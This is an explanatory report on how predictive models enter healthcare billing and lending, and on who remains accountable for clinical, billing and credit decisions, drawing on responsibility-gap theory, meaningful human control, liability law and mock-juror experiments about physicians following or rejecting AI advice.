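# Human accountability for clinical, billing and credit decisions when AI informs healthcare financing

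## What is healthcare financing, and where does a predictive model enter it?

Healthcare financing is how hospitals, clinics and physicians get paid for care. In the United States, most of the money comes from public or private insurers and some from patients. Little of it arrives on the day of the visit, so lenders make loans both to providers that are waiting for insurers to pay and to patients who cannot pay their share of a bill at once.

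Predictive models are now used at several points in healthcare financing. A predictive model is software that uses past data to estimate something, such as the chance that an insurer will refuse a bill or that a borrower will stop repaying. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey report from the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of American hospitals reported having predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. Among the hospitals that used it, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, or a little over four in ten of all hospitals. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) says these billing uses include predicting claim denials. Predictive AI was less common in independent hospitals, 37% of which used it, than in hospitals that belong to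 a larger system, where the figure was 86%.

The people who receive these estimates remain accountable for what they do next. A physician is accountable for the treatment and a biller for the accuracy of the bill. A credit officer, the lender's employee with authority to approve, refuse or change a loan, is accountable for the lending. Following one bill from the visit to the bank helps show where their decisions connect.

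### The path of a claim

A claim is a provider's request that an insurer pay for care already given. It starts with the clinical note. For an infusion, which delivers a drug through a vein, the National Infusion Center Association's guide *Understanding Copay Accumulators* advises providers to record why the treatment was necessary, the drug and dose, how and where staff gave it, and the start and stop times. The guide warns that missing records are often the reason for a denial, which is an insurer's refusal to pay a claim or approve care.

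Billing staff turn the note into standard codes for the diagnosis and each procedure. They are part of the revenue-cycle staff, the provider's employees or contractors who code, bill, appeal and collect. Petrov and Khuntia's *Revenue Cycle Management (RCM) and Medical Claims Processing* defines the revenue cycle as the process from the patient's registration to the final payment of the bill. For some treatments, staff must also obtain prior authorization, the insurer's approval before care is given.

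The coded claim then goes through a clearinghouse, an intermediary between providers and insurers. According to *The Growing Importance of AI in the Revenue Cycle Management Marketplace*, by the investment bank William Blair, the insurer next checks the claim against its payment rules and data requirements, calculates what it owes, and pays or denies the claim. One of those rules is medical necessity, the standard an insurer uses to decide whether care was clinically justified and therefore covered.

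Even when an insurer pays a claim, the provider rarely receives the full amount billed. In *Pattern Intelligence*, Lodhiya and McManus (2026) give a sample claim for a knee operation with an office visit and imaging. The provider charged $4,150. Its contract with the insurer set the expected payment at $2,480, and the insurer paid $2,168. The provider could never have collected the $1,670 between the charge and the expected payment, because list prices routinely exceed contract rates. The remaining $312 is an underpayment that a biller might pursue. The insurer's reply includes adjustment codes that explain such gaps. In this example, one code marks a charge above the fee schedule, and another marks a service that the insurer treats as part of a different payment.

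Outright denials are common. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data on insurance plans offered through HealthCare.gov, found that insurers denied 19% of in-network claims, about 85 million. That count excludes claims that insurers first denied and then paid after the provider resubmitted them. Of the reasons insurers recorded, 25% were administrative, such as missing information or late filing, 9% concerned a missing authorization or referral, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. These figures are rough because one claim can carry several reasons and insurers filed 36% of the reasons under "other". Still, among the reasons insurers name, paperwork problems are far more common than clinical disagreement, and providers can often fix them before submitting the claim.

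After a denial, the provider can correct and resubmit the claim, or someone can appeal. In KFF's data, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of appeals. Some patients who lose an appeal can then request an independent external review. The share of the bill that the insurance plan leaves to the patient, such as a deductible or copayment, becomes the patient's balance. The provider may collect it, spread it over instalments, write it off, or send it to a collection agency.

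### Credit for the provider and credit for the patient

Infusion clinics illustrate why providers borrow. Under "buy and bill", the clinic buys the drug, gives it to the patient and only then bills the insurer. NICA puts the average yearly cost of an infusion patient at between $32,000 and $136,000. The clinic often has to pay the drug supplier within 30 or 60 days, and the insurer may pay later than that. *Beyond the Denial* (2026), the law firm Barclay Damon's guide to recovering infusion claims, also describes clinics as paying for the drug up front, so a denial leaves the clinic unpaid for both the drug and its work.

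The clinic's main asset is its unpaid claims, and a lender can advance money against them. According to ABF Journal's *It’s about Collections*, written by an examiner who inspects borrowers for such lenders, payment may take 120 days or more, and nobody knows what a claim is worth until the payers have settled it. Lenders therefore estimate the net collectible value, which is the cash the provider can realistically expect after contract discounts and losses, instead of relying on the billed total. They test this estimate with a static pool analysis, in which they take all the claims from one past period and trace how much money came in, how fast, and why the rest did not. The result helps them set the borrowing base (the value of unpaid claims they will lend against) and the advance rate (the share of that base they pay out).

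Financing contracts differ on who bears the loss when an insurer refuses to pay. With an ordinary loan, the provider owes the money regardless. In factoring, where a finance company advances cash on submitted claims, the infusion center also carries the credit risk, according to NICA's *Navigating Financial Options to Improve Your Infusion Center's Performance*. A newer product from the start-up Thrivory shifts the loss to the funder. It offers up to 80% of a claim's expected value within hours, and the company promises to absorb the loss if the insurer denies the claim, according to a press release published by Financial IT, *Thrivory Raises $3.5 Million in Equity and Unlocks Up to $25 Million* (2025). The company describes this as settlement without debt, but economically it works much like a loan against claims, and the funder depends heavily on accurately forecasting what insurers will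 pay.

Lending to patients is a separate business. *Qualifying for Medical Receivables Financing*, a lender's guide from Biz2Credit, explains that a provider usually cannot borrow against the balance a patient owes personally, because no insurer backs it. Instead, the patient may borrow directly through a medical credit card or an instalment loan. The finance company pays the provider and collects from the patient over time. The lender's risk depends on the income and debts of the patient, who often did not choose the timing or size of the expense.

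### Four estimates

Models in this field produce four main kinds of estimate, each from different data.

| Estimate | Data behind it | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of denial | Past claims matched with insurers' replies: codes, charges, insurer, patient's age and sex | Billing staff; a lender that funds claims |
| Amount and date of payment | Past payments and contract rates, by insurer and service | Billing and finance staff; a lender that funds claims |
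| Patient's ability to pay | Past bills and payments, insurance coverage | The provider's billing office |
| Chance of default | For a person, bank and credit records; for a clinic, its accounts and record of collections | The credit officer |

Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Claim*, describe an early model for predicting claim denials. They trained a neural network on 2.9 million claims from two American health systems, pairing each claim with the insurer's reply. For a new claim, the network estimated the probability of denial, the likely reasons, and the number of days until the insurer's first response, and it flagged the fields most worth checking. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, add a step that recalculates the probability of denial as if the provider had obtained prior authorization. They tested their system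 on synthetic claims, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict real insurers' decisions.

The definition of "denial" varies between models. Kim and colleagues counted a claim as denied if the insurer's reply contained one of a chosen set of reason codes. Campos and colleagues also counted claims that the insurer paid in part. Under that definition, a 30% chance of denial includes many cases in which the insurer still pays something. Those payments matter a great deal to a lender estimating losses but little to a biller looking for errors.

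Headline accuracy figures also need careful reading. Thrivory says in a press release that its platform predicts claim outcomes with 96% accuracy, but it doesn't define an outcome or describe a test. According to Kim and colleagues, insurers initially deny 5 to 11% of hospital claims. At those rates, a program that always predicted "paid" would be right for 89 to 95% of claims without identifying any denials.

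Lenders are most interested in forecasts of how much a claim will pay and when. On one health system's claims, the network in *Deep Claim* cut the average error in the predicted response date by about 24%, from 6.4 days to roughly 4.9, compared with always guessing the average. The response can be a refusal, so predicting its date is only part of forecasting cash. *Thrivory*, a page published by Trinity Capital, one of the funders of the company Thrivory, lists timing, amount and denial risk as outputs of the company's models. A healthcare banking executive at Huntington, an American bank, called AI estimates of a claim's cash value and payment date "a game changer" for lenders and investors. Both firms have services to sell, and neither page reports how accurate the forecasts were.

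Estimates about patients rest on weaker evidence. ADSC, a software vendor, names prior payment history and insurance coverage among the factors in its payment predictions. Such data can show whether a person is likely to pay without showing whether they can afford to. For example, someone who paid the last bill by falling behind on rent would look likely to pay the next one. Default scores use a wider range of data. Mastercard's *Going with the cash flow* describes a two-digit score, built for lending in general, that uses bank-account data such as overdrafts, rent payments and the steadiness of income to predict whether a borrower will make or miss a payment.

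### Who decides, and who answers

This report uses four terms that are easily confused. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce with damages or penalties. A biller who lets an appeal deadline pass is accountable to a supervisor but may not be liable. Final authority is the power to make the decision that takes effect, whatever the model recommends. An override is a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

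How much final authority a person actually exercises depends on how the software connects to the work. Suppose a model estimates a high chance that a claim will be denied. In an advisory arrangement, the biller sees the estimate, and nothing happens until she acts. Campos and colleagues designed their system this way, with human oversight of final claim decisions. In a default arrangement, the software holds every claim above some threshold until the biller releases it. She can still override the hold, but doing nothing now means accepting it. In an automatic arrangement, the software corrects and submits the claim, or pays out an advance on it, and no person looks at that case because the only human decision was the earlier choice of rule.

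The same model can serve in all three arrangements, and a manager can switch it between them by changing a setting. Commercial pressure favors automation because speed is much of what vendors sell. On its page, Huntington imagines software that would code a claim within minutes of a patient's discharge so that a funder could buy the claim the same day, with staff involved mainly in exceptional cases. In its release, Thrivory promises same-day settlement at the point of submission and mentions no person who approves each advance.

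### The infusion clinic

A hypothetical infusion clinic buys its drugs up front and borrows against its unpaid claims. It subscribes to payment forecasts from a single vendor, whose model estimates, for each treatment, the chance that the insurer will deny the claim and the likely payment amount and date. The physician sees the forecast when ordering the drug, the biller sees it before submitting the claim, and the clinic's lender receives it for every unpaid claim in the borrowing base.

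Most of this arrangement already exists. NICA presents Thrivory's analytics and cash advances to infusion centers as one package. Redesign Health, which built Thrivory, reports in *Giving Independent Medical Practices the Cash Flow They Need to Thrive* that a behavioral health practice used the platform both to prevent denials and to get cash sooner. The physician's view of the forecast was added for this example.

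Suppose the forecast shows a high risk of denial. The physician decides whether this patient needs this drug. The insurer's likely refusal is not evidence about that need, though it may be a reason to write a fuller note or seek authorization first. The biller decides whether the claim matches the care recorded in the note, and whether to send it now or correct it. The credit officer decides how much to lend while the claim is unpaid, and judges whether the clinic could repay the loan if the insurer never paid. Each has final authority over their own decision. The model instead estimates what the insurer will decide under its own rules.

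## Why keep the final decision with a person?

The infusion clinic's manager could let the software submit or hold claims without a biller, and the lender could let it release advances without a credit officer. There are five main arguments against doing so. Only people and organizations can hold a license, pay damages or face sanctions. The person affected deserves reasons and a way to contest them. The person deciding may know facts that are missing from the data. A model may serve the interests of whoever bought it. People take more care over a decision when they expect to answer for it. Each argument has some force, but they don't all support the same arrangement, and a person who never looks at an individual case could meet the requirements of some.

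### Someone has to answer for the result

Software cannot lose a medical license or pay a court judgment. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) calls it a category error to say "the algorithm decided," because people build the product and their interests shape what it does. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) write that holding an AI system liable is still some way off and may not be appropriate. So a person or an organization has to answer for the decision, though it is less clear that anyone can always do so fairly.

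Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so the operator is responsible for the results when the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after its sale, because its behavior then depends partly on what happened during use. For example, Matthias describes an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, and nobody in the building controlled it. Matthias calls such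 cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

Matthias rejects the remedy of having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example, in a footnote, is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its designers meant it for places without a senior pathologist, so requiring one would defeat its purpose. The infusion clinic does have experts, but it bought the forecasts partly because its biller cannot study every claim closely. Checking every forecast would use up much of the time the software saves.

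The gap would be widest at the clinic in automatic mode. Suppose the vendor's model keeps learning from insurers' replies, and after a few unusual denials it starts holding every claim for a new drug. One claim, which the biller never saw, misses the insurer's filing deadline. The vendor's engineers could not have predicted this, but the manager chose automatic mode and could have asked for an alert before each deadline. Matthias similarly says that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together, although they can differ. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some forms of legal liability require only simple causal control, so a court may order compensation even where nobody deserves blame.

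*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, reframes the problem as a "control gap". On this view, the task is to build systems with a morally acceptable level of risk rather than to find someone to blame for the harm. At the clinic, the deadline alert would matter more than a later dispute over fault.

### Reasons, and someone who can change the answer

If a poor forecast for one drug leads the physician to choose another, the patient can fairly ask why, as can the clinic when the credit officer cuts its advance. People expect it to help if a person makes the decision. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, research suggests that people see humans as better at considering individual circumstances, and some studies indicate that they think a human would be easier to persuade. Patients may also assume that a doctor can explain a diagnosis that came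 from software. But the same article warns that even a purely symbolic human presence can make automated decisions feel more familiar. Adding a person can therefore make a process more acceptable without giving anyone better reasons for the decisions.

Whether the credit officer can give real reasons depends on what information reached her. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds a decision needs and the grounds that the person authorizing it can see, understand and challenge. The gap opens when assumptions and warnings are lost as an analysis passes from one person to the next, even if everyone does competent work.

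The vendor's forecast might put the clinic's expected payment for a new drug at $9,000, with a warning that the figure is based on only 40 past claims. The clinic's finance staff copy the $9,000 into a spreadsheet without the warning, and the lender adds up the column. The credit officer approves the total, but she can't explain or defend the $9,000 figure because she never saw its main weakness. Hill has not tested this theory in organizations, but the example doesn't require anyone to be unusually careless.

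Explaining the model to the patient doesn't solve the problem either. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that explanations may shift perceived control from designers to the people subject to the decision. It concludes that this sense of control is too limited to make patients responsible for the outcome. A patient who learns that a missed payment lowered her score still has no say over how the score works. She needs someone with the power to correct a wrong record or set the result aside.

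### Missing facts and the buyer's interests

The person making a decision often has information that isn't in the database. In an example from Lawton and colleagues, software reads a diabetic patient's coded records and recommends starting insulin, but the clinician may decide against it after considering the patient's circumstances and wishes. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a prostate imaging tool whose assessment radiologists can confirm, modify or reject using patient information that the software lacks. At the infusion clinic, the physician may have a letter from another hospital about a bad reaction to the insurer's preferred drug. The biller may have heard on the phone that an insurer changed its authorization rules on Monday, and the credit officer may know that the clinic's only experienced biller has just resigned.

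A model may also have learned patterns from its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes the work of law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A payment model could fail the same way if its developers trained it on a large health system's claims and then sold it to a small clinic with different contracts.

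But people who have extra information don't always use it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favor of their own first impressions. Hill similarly argues that executives' experience can supply facts that a model lacks, but that confidence alone doesn't justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. An override is easiest to defend when the person can name the fact that the model was missing. For example, "The insurer changed its rule on Monday" is a much stronger reason to depart from a forecast than a general feeling that the number looks high.

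Even an accurate model can serve the wrong purpose, because the organizations that use it can have a financial interest in the forecast. A funder that buys claims gains from a low forecast because it pays less for each claim, while a clinic that borrows against its claims gains from a high one. Some vendors, such as Thrivory, sell both forecasts and cash advances, so the same company can have an interest in the estimate and in the deal that depends on it.

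Human review is a weak remedy for this, because the reviewer usually works for the buyer too. The clinic employs the biller, and a manager who judges her by the amount collected gives her little reason to correct a model that favors collections. The physician is in a better position because she has a professional duty to the patient. For billing and lending, it would help more to have someone independent of the sale examine what the vendor designed the model to predict and how the buyer uses it.

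### Does answering for a decision make people careful?

It seems plausible that people check their work more closely when they expect to explain it, but they may protect themselves instead of the patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means extra documentation and, if the tool is right, liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. A clinician who thinks mainly about her own liability has a reason to order the biopsy even when she believes the patient doesn't need it.

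Lawton and colleagues expect fear of liability to lead some clinicians to turn the software off, but they give no data on how many would. Fear of blame could have a similar effect in the billing office. If the manager criticizes the biller for every denial but never for delay, the biller will hold too many claims, and the clinic will wait longer for its money.

Motivation alone is also not enough. In Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say human judgment can protect patients only if the person knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. A biller with 400 claims to clear by five o'clock lacks the time, whatever the penalty for a mistake. The vendor and the clinic's manager may be able to prevent more errors, because a single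 correction to the model or its settings affects every later claim.

### What counts as meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed it without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify when a person's involvement amounts to control. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control much. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

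Tracking means that the whole system, people and software together, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. For example, a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this test because it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It labeled those photographs correctly but would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

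In a clinic, two patients may be prescribed the same drug and face the same risk that their insurers will refuse it, though one needs it far more urgently. The forecast should be the same for both because it estimates what the insurers will do, but the treatment decisions should differ because the patients' needs differ. If the physician considers need first and uses the forecast to decide how fully to document the case, the clinic's process responds to the right reason, the patient's need. If scheduling software moves patients with a high risk of denial to the back of the queue, the process responds to the insurer's habits instead, even if a physician formally approves the schedule. In billing, a suggested diagnosis code should change when the clinical note changes, and software that favored whichever code insurers pay most often would fail that test. In lending, the borrowing base should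 fall when the clinic's actual chances of collecting fall.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system must track. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and choosing among them is a moral question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adds that a system can track nearby reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. For example, billing software could follow a manager's instruction to raise the payment rate and thereby defeat the physician's reason for ordering the drug. People can also have full control of a system and use it for a bad purpose.

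*Meaningful human control* (2021) explains tracing as the condition that at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, both morally and technically, what it can do, how it behaves and what effects it may have. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as it does with a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and if one of those people failed in their duty, responsibility may pass to them.

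The infusion clinic could easily fail this condition. The vendor's engineer understands the model but may not know that a lender uses its forecasts to set a borrowing base. The physician knows the patient but not the training data, and the credit officer sees only totals. Perhaps nobody understands how these parts affect one another. The clinic could help by assigning one manager to find out which insurers and drugs the training data covered, test the forecasts on the clinic's own past claims, and record who relies on them. Neither condition requires a person to approve each claim, so an automatic system might meet both. Having a biller click "release" 400 times a day might not be enough to meet either.

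### The case for taking the person out

Human review can also make decisions worse. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician to catch its errors is likely to worsen the results. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the essay, which cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in support. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) likewise points to complex medical reasoning tasks on which AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI.

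A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose software makes the right call on 95 of 100 claims, and a biller reverses ten of its decisions. If only three of those ten were wrong, she corrects three errors but introduces seven, and accuracy falls to 91%. Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect this pattern. The first is algorithm aversion: people tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. The second is deskilling, in which people who rely on software gradually lose the ability to do the task themselves and so become worse at checking the software's work.

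Software is also more consistent than people. A fixed model gives identical claims the same estimate every time, while two billers may disagree about the same claim. Treating patients or borrowers in the same position alike is a form of fairness that human discretion can undermine.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians and not replace their judgment. None of this refutes the argument, which depends on whether software is better at a given task.

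A clinic can more easily check whether software outperforms its staff in billing than in treatment. The insurer eventually pays or refuses each claim, so the clinic can compare the software's forecasts and the biller's with the outcome. A treatment decision depends partly on which risks and burdens the patient is willing to accept, and no later event reveals the correct answer. Lending falls between the two because a lender can easily observe repayment but must still choose how much risk to take.

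### Blame without control

A human decider who adds little accuracy may still be useful to everyone else by taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over.

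One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the remaining pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them by staying full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Yet within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them obscured the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. She finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. A few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is, but it is easy to imagine at a clinic,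 where a biller could be blamed for trusting a screen that showed "low risk" because nobody had updated the model for an insurer's new rule.

Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medical liability. They argue that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing legal responsibility for an AI system's recommendations as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares his own potential liability as an interest. The paper objects to what it calls the standard model, in which software makes a recommendation and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with her own decision. She may not know how the system reached its answer or for which patients it is less accurate. NHS England's guidance nevertheless leaves the final decision with her and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

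In the paper's 2024 account of English law, the clinician is the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the developer must prove a defect in software that is hard to inspect, and software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer will usually pay, but only after a court finds the clinician at fault.

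Lawton and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the law. The software could predict the outcomes of each treatment option, such as blood test results or the risk of a heart attack, for the patient and clinician to discuss, instead of recommending a treatment. A more advanced system could join their discussion. Lawton and colleagues also discuss insurance schemes that pool the risk between clinicians and developers, and they call for reform of product liability so that developers are liable for defective advice. They concede that redesigning the software may not remove the clinician's liability, but they argue that she could accept it more comfortably for a decision she understood and made.

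The infusion clinic could adopt the first of these designs fairly easily. The physician's screen could show the chance of denial for each suitable drug, with and without prior authorization, instead of "high risk, consider another drug". Campos and colleagues' system already makes this comparison. The physician would still have to decide which drug suits the patient, but the software would no longer give her a recommendation to accept or reject.

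Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Viewpoint, a signed opinion article, that *The Lancet* published on June 6, 2026. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reproduces the article's summary and some extracts. In the authors' view, human-in-the-loop oversight of health AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three connected reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities at a scale that was not possible before.
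- Oversight that assumes a single, neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.
- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning what the software produces.

A reviewer who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice a pattern that appears only across thousands. The Viewpoint therefore proposes three remedies that reach beyond the individual clinician: AI should be one input to clinical deliberation, communities should have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability should move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. These are proposals, and the summary reports no trial of any of them. A small infusion clinic would also struggle to run a community board on its own.

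In the *Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues doubt that a clinician can reliably correct the software, because they worry that clinicians defer to it too often. Emanuel and colleagues, in *JAMA*, share that doubt but worry that clinicians override it too often. Both can be right about different settings. Hill cites experiments in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and others in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

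### Each case, or the system as a whole?

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, someone reviews the software's output and decides whether to use it. With a human on the loop, the software acts first, and staff review selected actions afterward or handle the cases it escalates. Not all of the five arguments require a human in the loop.

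| Argument | Who must be involved | At the infusion clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Only people and organizations can hold a license, pay damages or face sanctions | Someone who answers for the system, and a license holder for any act the law reserves to one | The physician prescribes. A funder could automate its advances if it answers for the losses |
| The person affected deserves reasons and a way to contest them | A person for each objection, with power to change the result | A staff member reconsiders a decision when the patient objects |
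| The decider may know facts that the data lack | A person for each case, where such facts are common | The physician considers every patient. The biller handles unusual claims |
| A model may serve the buyer's interests | Someone independent who examines the system | An outside auditor compares the vendor's forecasts with the payments that arrived |
| People take more care when they must answer | Whoever can prevent the error | The biller for a mistake she could have seen, the manager for a bad setting, the vendor for a faulty model |

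The only reason that regularly justifies having a person decide each case is that the AI may lack relevant facts, and this reason is strongest for treatment decisions. For most routine claims, the clinical note and the insurer's rules already contain the relevant facts, so a biller could concentrate on exceptions.

Price favors a similar shift in medicine, according to The Regulatory Review. For now, he would give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test medical AI for use with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its work after it reaches the market. Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU's AI Act also provide for oversight of the system itself. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, each high-risk system needs qualified staff with the authority and technical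 means to adapt it or switch it off.

In claims processing, a name on each decision can be a poor substitute for that kind of oversight. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article by Knight produced by the software company CureIS Healthcare, describes health plans where reviewers study the most complex recommendations, check the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. The system then records a name and a time. Knight would have people set the rules, approve changes to them and judge the exceptions, while software handles the clear cases. Her company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the division of labor fits the argument from missing facts.

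The main weakness of an audit is that it finds errors only after the software has acted. If a weekly sample shows that the software wrongly held some claims, the biller can usually release them a few days late. But if the sample shows that the clinic postponed infusions for patients whose insurers seemed likely to refuse payment, those patients have already gone without treatment.

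## What does the clinician answer for?

If the infusion clinic postpones a drug and the patient gets worse, she can sue the physician for malpractice. In either the United States or Germany, she would have to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her by doing so (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

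The breach is often the hardest part to prove. Courts compare what the physician did with the standard of care, meaning the care a competent physician would have given in the same circumstances. A bad outcome does not prove a breach, because competent treatment sometimes fails.

American courts traditionally judged physicians by what physicians customarily do. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, according to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Under either standard, each side usually hires an expert, and a lay jury decides whom to believe. German judges appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, which protects a doctor who acted in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would accept. Since the *Bolitho* decision of 1997, they have been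 able to reject such an opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

### Advice that proves right or wrong

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined when a physician who receives advice from software faces liability under American law. They reasoned from general principles because there was "essentially no case law" on medical AI at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They worked through eight scenarios and concluded that a physician faces liability only if she departs from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result.

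The eight scenarios consist of four cases, each with two versions. The software recommends the usual treatment in one version and an unusual treatment in the other.

| What happens | Effect on the patient | If the advice was standard care | If the advice was not standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician follows advice that proves right | No injury | Not liable | Not liable |
| Physician follows advice that proves wrong | Injury | Not liable | Liable |
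| Physician rejects advice that proves right | Injury | Liable | Not liable |
| Physician rejects advice that proves wrong | No injury | Not liable | Not liable |

Although the software's accuracy determines whether the patient is harmed, the physician's liability depends on the standard of care. If the software correctly recommends an unusually large dose of a cancer drug and the physician gives the usual dose instead, the physician is not liable on this analysis, even if the patient does badly and the larger dose would have helped her.

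Price and colleagues pointed out that if standard care is always the safe choice, a cautious physician will use AI only to confirm what she already planned to do and will ignore it when it could improve on current practice. They expected the law to change as AI became more common. MedTech Dive reports that they think AI may eventually become part of the standard of care. According to HealthExec, they also predicted that physicians would be able to defend an unusual treatment by citing the software's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it.

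The table simplifies a real trial by treating the standard of care as a known fact, when the two sides' experts will usually disagree about it. A physician could also use the software carelessly, for example by relying on it for a child when its developers tested it only on adults.

### What mock jurors decide

Tobia and colleagues tested this reasoning on potential jurors. In March 2020, they gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a scenario from Price and colleagues. In each, a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers analyzed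 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or had other problems.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults.

| Advice and decision | American adults, 2020 | American adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
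| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Participants in all three surveys were hardest on the physician who rejected standard advice, as Price and colleagues would expect. But rejecting the nonstandard dose and giving the usual one did little to help a physician. Americans rated the physician who did this slightly below the one who accepted the nonstandard dose, although the difference was not statistically significant in 2023. Jurors apparently give some weight to the software's advice as well as to ordinary practice.

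Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings fall in the same order. But rejecting standard advice lowered the physician's rating by only 0.7 points in 2023, compared with 1.9 in 2020. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so the difference may not reflect a change in public opinion.

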